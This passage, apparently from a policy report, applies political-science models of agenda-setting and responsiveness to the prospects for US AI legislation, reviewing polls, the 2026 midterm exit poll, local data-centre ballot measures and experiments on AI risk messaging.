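This is good evidence that the pattern exists, but weaker evidence of what causes it. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* raises the possibility that governments soon reverse some of the apparent large policy changes. Baumgartner (2012) thinks large changes are likely when the existing policy is badly discredited just as new ideas become credible, but he admits that researchers have no full theory of the status quo's power.

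After the hacking model's release, hearings should increase well before any law changes, because a hearing faces much less friction. The news might also lead other bodies, such as the intelligence or armed services committees, to take up the issue. Nobody knows how much pressure is needed to produce a law, so it could take one more jump or ten. Any law that did pass would probably make a large change.

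### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland examined what happened in American politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called such disasters focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal a risk of greater future harm, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time.

When an event happens suddenly, the people who normally control the issue can't prepare a defence before everyone else hears about it. Reporters cover the event, and groups that already wanted change can point to the damage as proof that it is needed. Legislators then hold hearings, but whether they pass anything depends heavily on whether an organised group has a proposal ready.

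For example, Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The president signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The spill made the issue urgent, but Congress had already done much of the legislative work. Major laws also followed the drug disasters of the twentieth century, which a later section covers.

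On a strict reading of the theory, a capability jump that harms nobody changes very little, because there are no victims, no pictures of damage and nobody demanding compensation. But Birkland's definition includes events that reveal possible future harm, so the hacking model might count as a weak focusing event if its abilities were frightening enough. It would still lack some of the surprise, because the company and its testers would have known about the model for weeks and might have briefed officials before the announcement.

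### The thermostat

In the models above, the public reacts to problems and events. It may also react to what the government has already done, as Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed. In his model,

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy the public wants, P is the current level, and R is the demand for more. When P is below P*, people ask for more policy, as a thermostat turns on the heat when a room is too cold. Once the government supplies more policy, R falls even though P* hasn't changed.

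Suppose we could measure the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 100:

| Situation | P* | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capability jump | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The jump happens and the public doesn't notice | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The public notices and wants stricter rules | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| A law then raises strictness to 50 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| The law instead goes as far as 65 | 55 | 65 | −10 |

In the last row, the public wants weaker rules than the current ones, but stricter rules than it wanted at the start. R can also rise with no change in what people want. For example, if a federal rule overrode stricter state laws (known as pre-emption) and cut P from 20 to 10, R would rise by 10.

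Wlezien tested the model on government spending. Surveys had asked Americans almost every year whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. He took the percentage who said "too little", subtracted the percentage who said "too much", and compared yearly changes in the result with changes in the money Congress had approved. For defence between 1977 and 1991, if feelings about the Soviet Union stayed the same, his estimates give

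change in net support = 11.53 − 2.70 × (percentage rise in defence appropriations, after inflation)

A 10% rise in appropriations reduced net support for more spending by about 15 points. Net support stayed level if appropriations rose by about 4.3%.

Support for defence spending also depended on feelings about the Soviet Union. When net dislike of the country rose by 10 points, net support for spending rose by about 6.6 points that year and 6 more the next. The Soviet Union didn't attack the United States during this period, so a perceived threat was enough to increase P*. This is the best reason in Wlezien's results to think the public might demand a law after a capability jump that has harmed nobody.

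But the defence result rests on only 15 yearly observations, and the response was much weaker elsewhere. A 1% rise in total social spending reduced net support by only 0.18 points on average. People generally did not respond to appropriations for particular social programmes, though welfare was a partial exception. The model also worked badly for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, where Wlezien thought the public took in little information about policy. AI law seems closer to space exploration than to defence in this respect, at least until the issue becomes much more salient.

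Wlezien and Stuart Soroka (whose work is discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?*, 2022) later found that people can tell fairly well from ordinary news coverage which way national policy is heading, so they can respond without knowing the details. But this may be true only of familiar issues. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, limit the thermostat model to issues that divide the parties, and propose different models for nonpartisan issues and for long-term cultural change. If AI does not become a partisan issue, the thermostat may be the wrong model for it.

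The thermostat model also implies that a weak law with a grand title could satisfy most of the demand for a strong one, because the public responds to the P it perceives.

### How often policy follows opinion

All this matters for lawmaking only if governments respond to opinion. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) examined 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked whether policy had moved in the same direction. Policy moved the same way in 43% of cases, moved the opposite way in 22% and did not change in about a third. Among the cases in which policy clearly moved, it followed the direction of opinion about 66% of the time.

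Chance alone would give 50%, so the relationship is moderate. Agreement was closer when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. Page and Shapiro also found signs that opinion influenced policy more than policy influenced opinion. But they warned against concluding that American government is responsive in general. Pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues, where politicians have the most reason to listen, so the figure may be too high for obscure ones.

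Matching the direction of a change is an easy test to pass, since policy can move towards what the majority wants and still fall far short of it. Alan Monroe compared policy directly with the majority's preference and found that they agreed in 63% of cases in 1960–79 but only 55% in 1980–91.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, has the most pessimistic findings. Their database covers 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource. For each issue, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and whether the government adopted the proposed change within four years.

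Considered alone, the preferences of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. Going from the lowest to the highest level of support raised the estimated chance of adoption by 64 percentage points. Once Gilens and Page controlled for the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups, this fell to 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was 76 points for the affluent and 56 for interest groups. In a passage that Econlib (2014) quotes, they argue that poor data can't easily explain the result, because they had measured ordinary citizens' preferences more directly than those of the other two groups.

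Bashir (2015) criticized these conclusions, arguing that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people and that they got their way about as often as the affluent when the two groups disagreed. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The two groups' preferences were strongly correlated (about 0.78), which makes it hard to tell whose preferences mattered.

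In a simpler comparison in 2017, Soroka and Wlezien, with J. Alexander Branham, found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent won 53% of the time and the middle won 47%. This suggests that average citizens have some influence, although a group can also win by luck or because a powerful lobby happens to agree with it.

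So the claim of near-zero influence is probably too strong. The critics' objections do much less to weaken another of Gilens and Page's findings, which matters more here. When a narrow majority favoured a change, the government adopted it about 30% of the time, and when 80% of the public favoured it, the government still did so only about 43% of the time. Enns and Wlezien likewise mention a bias towards the status quo in Gilens's earlier work. A very popular AI bill should therefore have a better chance than an unpopular one, but its popularity alone is not enough reason to expect it to pass.

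### Why a large majority may get no law

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate voted on wider background checks for gun buyers. About nine in ten Americans told pollsters they were in favour. Even with that support and the shooting as a focusing event, the proposal failed, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

Low salience is one reason a popular bill can fail, especially when opponents care more about the issue than supporters do. Suppose 75% of voters support an AI bill and 25% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would let the issue decide their vote, a legislator who backs the bill gains 1.5% of the electorate and loses 2.5%, so voting against it is safer. Polls can also overstate how firm support is. In 2016, Maine's voters narrowly rejected a gun background-check proposal, although the idea was very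 popular in national surveys.

Party leaders may also keep a bill off the agenda. Suppose the majority party has 220 of the 435 seats in the House, and 100 of its members support a bill along with 200 members of the minority. The bill has 300 supporters and would pass easily. But most of the majority party opposes it, so the Speaker has a strong reason never to allow a vote. Only a discharge petition could then force one, and members who support the bill may still refuse to sign the petition.

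The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why organised opponents have an advantage. A rule might cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $20 a year to each of 100 million households. The public would gain $2 billion in the first year, twice the companies' total cost. Yet each company would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write to Congress over $20. Larger companies may favour a rule they already follow, however, and their support could help a bill as much as their opposition would hurt it.

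Legislators may also refuse a compromise because they expect a better deal after the next election. Let a compromise now be worth 50 points to each of two parties, a law written after winning be worth 80, and a law written by the other side be worth 20. If a party thinks it will win with probability p, waiting is worth

80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p

Waiting is worth more than 50 points to a party whenever p is above one half. A party that thinks it has a 60% chance values waiting at 56 points. If the other side agrees about the odds, it could offer that party 56 of the 100 points now, and both would be content. But if each party thinks it has a 60% chance, each wants 56 points, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Members of Congress had a similar choice before the 2026 elections. Fast AI progress makes waiting more dangerous for the country, but it changes this calculation only if the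 parties expect to share the harm from delay.

### How the predictions differ

An anticipatory law, one passed before the harm it addresses has happened on a large scale, would fit Kingdon's model well but would be hard to explain if legislatures acted only after disasters. A rush of hearings with no law would best fit punctuated equilibrium, though we would also expect it if companies were blocking a bill. The models overlap, and more than one may be right about different parts of the process. The last row of the table gives the prediction that follows from Gilens and Page's findings, taken at face value.

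| Model | What a law usually requires | After a capability jump that has harmed nobody | After a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Public alarm that lasts long enough to pass a bill | Worried experts and little public interest, or a short burst of alarm | Strong interest that fades as the costs become clear |
| Three streams | A recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics at the same time | A law is possible if a bill is ready and the politics are favourable | A window opens, but probably closes unused if no bill is ready |
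| Punctuated equilibrium | Enough pressure to overcome institutional friction | More hearings first, then a large change at an unpredictable date | The large change comes sooner |
| Focusing events | Sudden harm and an organised group ready to use it | Very little, unless the news reveals a frightening future harm | Hearings quickly, and a law if a group has a proposal ready |
| Thermostat | A gap between the policy people want and the policy they think they have | Demand rises if people notice the jump and feel threatened | Demand rises sharply, then falls once the government appears to have acted |
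| Influence of the affluent and organised groups | Support from these groups, or at least weak opposition | A law passes mainly if the affluent and the companies want one | Public anger matters mainly if it changes what these groups will accept |

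## Polls and votes on AI from 2022 to 2026

Several of the models above depend on whether the public notices a jump in AI capability and how much it then cares. Polls and election results are the best evidence on both, but they measure four different things. Direction is the side people take, such as whether they want stricter rules for AI. Knowledge is what they believe AI can do and how accurate those beliefs are. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others. Voting is how they cast their ballots. A retired bus driver may favour strict rules, never have used a chatbot, worry mainly about grocery prices and vote for the party he has supported for forty years. A pollster who asks him only about rules will count him among the large majority who want the government to regulate AI.

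Most AI polls are about direction, which is also where pollsters have most often repeated a question in the same words.

### Concern rose in 2023 and then levelled off

One of the longest American series belongs to Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation. It asks adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both:

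| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In its summary, Pew Research Center (2026) compares the latest figure of 52% with 37% in 2021. The comparison is accurate, but nearly all of the rise happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the other surveys had similar margins, the margin on a difference between two of them is about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2), so the small changes since 2023 could easily be noise.

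The December 2022 survey took place two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had tried it. Concern then rose 14 points in under eight months, which is fast for public opinion. Concern stayed within two points of the new level for the next three years, while the time horizon of frontier models kept doubling every few months.

Lippmann would probably have said that people formed a picture of AI in 2023 and have fitted the news into it ever since. But Pew's question offers only three answers, so a person whose mild unease has turned into dread gives the same answer as before. The total can also hide changes within groups. Pew Research Center (2026) found that worry among young adults has kept rising while their excitement has fallen.

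The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked a wider set of questions about AI and science in October 2025, and the results were also similar to those of its 2022 survey.

The pattern also appears internationally. The polling company Ipsos runs an annual survey, the AI Monitor, in about 30 countries. The average share who said that products and services using AI made them nervous was 39% in late 2021, 52% in mid-2023, 50% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. The countries surveyed varied a little from year to year, but the average jumped and then levelled off at about the same time as in Pew's surveys.

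In a second international series, by contrast, the share of adults who were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks rose from 50% to 57%. Ipsos (2024) interviewed about 17,000 adults in 17 countries for Google in autumn 2023, and Ipsos (2025) interviewed about 21,000 in 21 countries a year later. Some of the rise may be due to the different set of countries. Still, opinion of AI is more favorable in much of the world than in the United States.

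### The same worry in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, 62% of American registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters. Over those 14 months, the frontier time horizon would have grown 4-fold if it doubled every seven months, or 11-fold if it doubled every four, the two doubling times used earlier. At first sight this is what a theory of opinion lag predicts, since AI became several times more capable while the public's answer stayed roughly the same.

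However, the August and October polls sampled different groups. In *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, Ipsos (2025) describes the August poll as a survey of 4,446 adults, whether or not they were registered to vote. Of those adults, 58% thought AI could risk the future of humankind and 20% disagreed, according to Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* The October figure is four points higher.

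Reuters may have compared registered voters with registered voters, in which case nothing changed. Suppose that three-quarters of adults are registered. For 62% of them to have agreed in August 2025 while all adults averaged 58%, only 46% of the unregistered can have agreed:

0.75 × 62 + 0.25 × 46 = 58

A gap of 16 points is large but possible, because people who don't register tend to follow the news less and are more likely to answer "don't know". The real change was probably between zero and four points.

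The question itself is a bigger problem, because someone who put the chance of disaster at 5% in 2023 and puts it at 30% now would say both times that AI "could" cause one. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. The three polls are worded differently, so we can't join them into a trend, but most Americans evidently accepted the possibility of catastrophe when the best models could do only a few minutes of skilled work. The flat result might mean that people haven't noticed the progress since then, or equally that they expected something like it.

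This makes the pair weak evidence for the claim that public opinion lags. The evidence would be stronger if people had started out complacent, because the late public Lippmann describes doesn't see the danger coming.

### Answers that changed

The public has become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew Research Center asked in August 2024 and again in June 2026 how AI would affect the number of U.S. jobs over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%. In both years, 5% expected more jobs. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

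People may be more worried about jobs because they hear about AI from employers and colleagues, whereas few have any experience of a system that escapes human control. But general pessimism about the economy could explain part of the change. In Gallup's monthly surveys, 61% of adults thought the economy was getting worse in July 2025 and 67% thought so a year later, and people who expect a recession may fear for their jobs whatever they think of AI.

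Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI's everyday effects. Quinnipiac University polled them in April 2025 and March 2026, and its second release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that a growing number thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. A slight majority also said AI was developing faster than they had expected. These respondents had noticed the speed, but they may still have had an outdated idea of what AI can do.

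The gap between the parties may also be growing. Ipsos found in August 2025 that majorities across partisan groups wanted regulation. By June 2026, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their household, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). In late September, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. These polls used different questions, so they do not prove that the gap has widened. If it has, Wlezien's thermostat becomes a better model of public opinion on AI.

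### Support for regulation before the incidents of 2026

In the August 2025 poll, Ipsos found that 68% of adults wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety and 61% for economic stability. That December, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Fox News). In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 77% considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. These polls preceded the AI security incidents of summer 2026, described in a later section.

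Concern about AI was also high in autumn 2026. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to Boston 25 News. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society. In August 2025, 47% had told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for humanity, but the two questions are too different to show whether the incidents had an effect. We would need an earlier poll with the same wording to know.

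Support was already so high partly because most people's worries had little to do with frontier models misbehaving, and people could hold them without following METR's results. In August 2025, 77% feared that America's rivals would use AI to cause political chaos, 71% feared permanent job losses, 66% feared that AI would replace in-person relationships and 61% were concerned about its electricity use. Two months earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) had found that 51% were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own.

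Most respondents also see no downside to regulation. Fox News did present a tradeoff when it asked voters in May whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, and 80% still chose protection. But innovation is an abstract thing to give up, and pollsters would probably get a lower figure if they asked people to accept a slower or more expensive version of a product they use every day.

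The thermostatic model suggests a third reason. The United States had very little federal law on AI, so even people who wanted only modest rules could truthfully say they wanted more. A large majority for "regulation" is therefore weak evidence of how much regulation people want, and even weaker evidence of whether they would support a particular bill.

None of this fits Lippmann's account of a public that vetoes a change of course. A majority already favoured federal rules in August 2025, more than a year before the midterms, so a lack of public support can't explain why there was no broad federal law during that year.

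### Wording and sponsors

In December 2025, 77% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity, according to EIN Presswire's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). In August, 58% had told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could risk humanity's future. Public opinion is unlikely to have shifted by 19 percentage points in four months. Saying you are concerned about a possibility is a weaker claim than asserting it, and the two pollsters sample differently.

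The wording and order of poll questions can change a result by much more than most real changes in opinion do. Pollsters can ask people to agree with a statement, which some do out of politeness. They can ask about jobs after six questions about disasters, or offer only two choices when many people would prefer something in between. The Fox question, for example, forced voters to choose between the public and innovation, though a law might serve both.

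Repeating a question in the same words keeps such a bias roughly constant, though it doesn't remove it. If a wording always adds 10 points, a change from 60% to 67% still shows a rise of seven points. Pew's change from 64% to 71% on jobs is therefore better evidence than a single figure of 80%.

Polls commissioned by advocates need to be read with particular care. A group that wants a strict AI law, or a company that opposes it, can test several descriptions of the law and publish only the result that suits it best, without falsifying anything. Few advocates will publish a poll that went badly for them, so the published ones are a biased selection. Companies that sell AI also commission polls. Google commissioned all three waves of the second international series above, including the latest, by Ipsos (2026), though Ipsos did publish the questions and results in full, so readers can judge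 the wording.

### Knowledge

About half of American adults do not use chatbots, and 24% use them daily, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The share who say they use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, although Pew has changed the question's wording in that time.

Using AI may not teach people much about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) draws on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. The researcher Katherine Ognyanova concludes that use seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, so the estimated levels may be inaccurate, but the finding fits the earlier worry that using a chatbot can itself create a stereotype.

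The repeated questions in these polls mostly ask how people feel about AI, not what they think it can do, so the claim that the public is two years behind is still a guess. Factual questions would make the lag fairly easy to measure. For example, a pollster could ask every few months whether the best AI systems can find an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help. The lag would be the time between the right answer changing from no to yes and most people answering yes. A dozen such questions would give a rough value for the adjustment time T in the equation above.

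Outdated beliefs about AI may also help opponents of a bill that names particular abilities, because opponents can call the danger science fiction and most voters have no way to check whether they are right.

### How much voters care

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considers AI policy to have been a total nonfactor in the 2024 presidential election and predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that it will be the most important issue in 2028. Polls from the months before the 2026 midterms put its importance between these extremes, depending on how the pollster asked.

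Gallup lets people name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July 2026, fewer than 0.5% of adults named the advancement of computers or technology in every month except April, when 1% did. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 people in July, so fewer than about six of them gave that answer. That month, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration.

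Voters seem to care more about AI when a pollster reads them a list of issues. In October, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), including 54% of those supporting Democratic candidates and 34% of those supporting Republicans. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. The percentages for all 16 add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important, and AI scored slightly below the average issue.

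In an AP-NORC poll that month, about four in ten registered voters said the next Congress should give high priority to new laws regulating AI. About eight in ten said the same of lowering living costs, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*.

Low salience explains much of why the large majorities for regulation had produced so little. Voters who do care about AI also need a party they prefer on the issue. AP-NORC found in September that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but about 40% trusted neither party on the subject and nearly 20% trusted both equally.

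Voters felt more strongly about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, than about AI policy. In Pew Research Center's October survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, including 43% who disliked them a lot. Only 8% liked such leaders. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them.

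### The exit poll of November 2026

The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in the exit poll NBC News published, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) treats this combined 56% as part of an apparent mandate for lawmakers to address AI.

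Nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor in their vote, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. About as many said the same of government corruption, as voters could choose more than one factor. When they had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most voters similarly named one of those two as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

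The format of the question explains much of the difference between these measures of salience:

| Poll | What people had to do | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, January–July 2026 | Name the country's most important problem unprompted | 1% or less |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Say whether new AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | About 40% |
| Pew, October 2026 | Say whether AI was very important to their vote | 44% |
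| Exit poll, November 2026 | Say whether data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

News reports also differ on what the exit poll's question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the subject as AI and data centres. Either way, the 56% includes both people who fear frontier models and people who don't want a data centre near their homes.

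CBS News reported a similar share, but this is not independent confirmation. The polling company SSRS ran the exit poll for a group of media organisations, including the major television networks, so both broadcasters were probably describing the same interviews. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, explains that early figures are the least reliable, because SSRS later adjusts them to match the election results. No adjustment can correct for the fact that people are poor judges of why they voted as they did. For example, someone who has always voted Democratic may sincerely name data centres because her candidate talked about them.

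### The ballot measures and the governors' races

Votes on local measures are better evidence than poll answers because they have consequences. The Free Press Journal reports that Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centres in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. Some banned or paused construction, while others limited energy use, required voters to approve new projects or only advised officials. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. Another tracker listed 33 measures as passed or leading on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted, so the total depends on what counts as a data-centre measure.

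The 40 wins out of 41 are less surprising given that 76% of voters in the exit poll opposed a new data centre in their community. If most towns resemble the country, nearly every measure against data centres will pass, and voters in towns that hold such a vote probably oppose them more than most. The result is better evidence that voters oppose data centres than of how much the issue matters to them.

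A ballot measure avoids the problem of salience because everyone who turns up to vote faces a single question on the issue, including those who barely care about it. A senator voting on a bill, by contrast, knows that voters will judge her on many subjects at once and that most will forget this vote. The local measures do show that some people cared enough to spend months getting them onto the ballot.

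Democrats who had campaigned partly for a pause in data-centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which their party had not held for decades. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had announced earlier in the year that the state would stop issuing new permits. His reversal is an example of a politician responding before an election rather than after it, although some permits still went through.

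It is hard to say how many votes any of this changed. President Trump's approval rating was 38% in the early exit poll, prices were high and the war with Iran was unpopular, so Democrats would probably have done well without the data centre issue. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) offers better evidence, from an August survey of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't establish whether opposing data centres led people to support Democrats or the reverse, since people often adopt the views of politicians they already like and Democrats had been campaigning on the subject for about a year.

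### Campaign money

AI companies and their critics also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes state AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. EIN Presswire, a press-release distributor, puts the two sides' combined spending on a single Democratic primary in Manhattan that June at roughly $60 million. The source is weak, but that would be an extraordinary sum for one House seat.

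The donations show how much a small number of donors care, but they are little evidence of what voters think. A company that would have to obey the rules also funded the side supporting regulation, whereas Olson's argument about organised interests would lead us to expect spending mainly by companies that want to avoid it. Such donations give a politician a reason to take a position on AI even if none of her constituents asks about it. They can also deter her from supporting a bill if she concludes that doing so will bring several million dollars of hostile advertising.

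### Power bills or frontier models

Amodei believes data centres stand in for wider anxieties about AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, likewise told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs and livelihoods as well as anger about energy prices. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, and unlike a frontier model, it needs permission from a local council.

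The exit poll gives some support for this. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that these voters opposed a local data centre, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. In the states CBS examined, majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas were opposed. Many of those voters can't have had a data centre planned nearby, so their own power bills and water supply are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

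People's own explanations point more to local harms. The Conversation reports that when respondents were asked to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life in their area and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Few people volunteered the cost of power, yet EIN Presswire cites a 2025 Quinnipiac poll in which 72% of opponents gave rising electricity costs as a concern. The question format may again explain the difference, since people agree with many reasons that they would not have thought of themselves. If so, more than 13% may distrust AI.

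On balance, voters in November 2026 seem to have mobilised mainly over local issues, with a dislike of AI making them more willing to object. This affects the kind of law they are likely to get. A town can ban a data centre, but it can't require a company in San Francisco to test a model's hacking ability. Even a national pause in data centre construction would limit the computing power available for AI without regulating how companies use what they already have.

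The two explanations also predict different things about the next few years. If voters mainly object to bills and noise, much of their anger would fade if a state made data centres pay for their own power and water, even with no new law on frontier models. If Amodei is right, the anger would shift to something else. A pollster could already begin to test the two explanations by describing a data centre that leaves local bills unchanged and asking respondents whether they would object to it. Half would be told that it will train AI, and the other half that it will store hospital records.

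## Experiments on what changes the minds of citizens and legislators

The question about hospital records would be an experiment, because each person would read one of two descriptions of the data centre, chosen at random. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, party, income and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the description must be the cause.

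Concern about AI rose 14 percentage points in Pew's surveys between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. During those months, Americans tried ChatGPT, read that leading researchers feared human extinction, and paid more for groceries. Pew had no comparison group that missed any of these experiences, so the trend alone cannot show which of them affected concern.

In the simplest experiment, the estimated effect is the average answer in the group that read something minus the average answer in the group that didn't. For a yes-or-no question on which people divide about evenly, the margin of error on that difference is roughly

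1.96 × √(0.5/n)

where n is the number of people in each group. With 600 in each group, the margin is 5.7 points. An experiment of this size can easily miss a real shift of three or four points, so "no effect" often means only that any effect was small.

Most experiments on opinion also measure it within minutes, when participants have read the text more closely than they would read a headline, have heard no opposing argument, and have had no time to forget. In 2006 the campaign of the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let the political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomise the timing and volume of its television advertising. The advertisements had a strong effect on voters, but it had mostly gone within a week or so. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) found a longer-lasting effect in Miami, where a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people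 for at least three months. But the canvassers asked people about their own experiences, which is quite different from giving them a news story to read, and few bills pass within three months.

### Stories of catastrophe and concern about present harms

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people recruited through an online survey platform, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

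One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

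The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk stories, compared with reading nothing. The P value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the stories had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if there were no real effects.

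| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
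| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The stories made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, though the clearest effect, 0.28, is only 7% of the length of a five-point scale. In the second study, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower, which suggests distraction, but that result narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not reappear in the third study, which had more participants. The other six estimates for immediate harms are all positive, although most are indistinguishable from zero. These results are fairly good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make people worry less about immediate harms such as deepfakes, at least in the minutes after reading.

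A legislature is different because its time is limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

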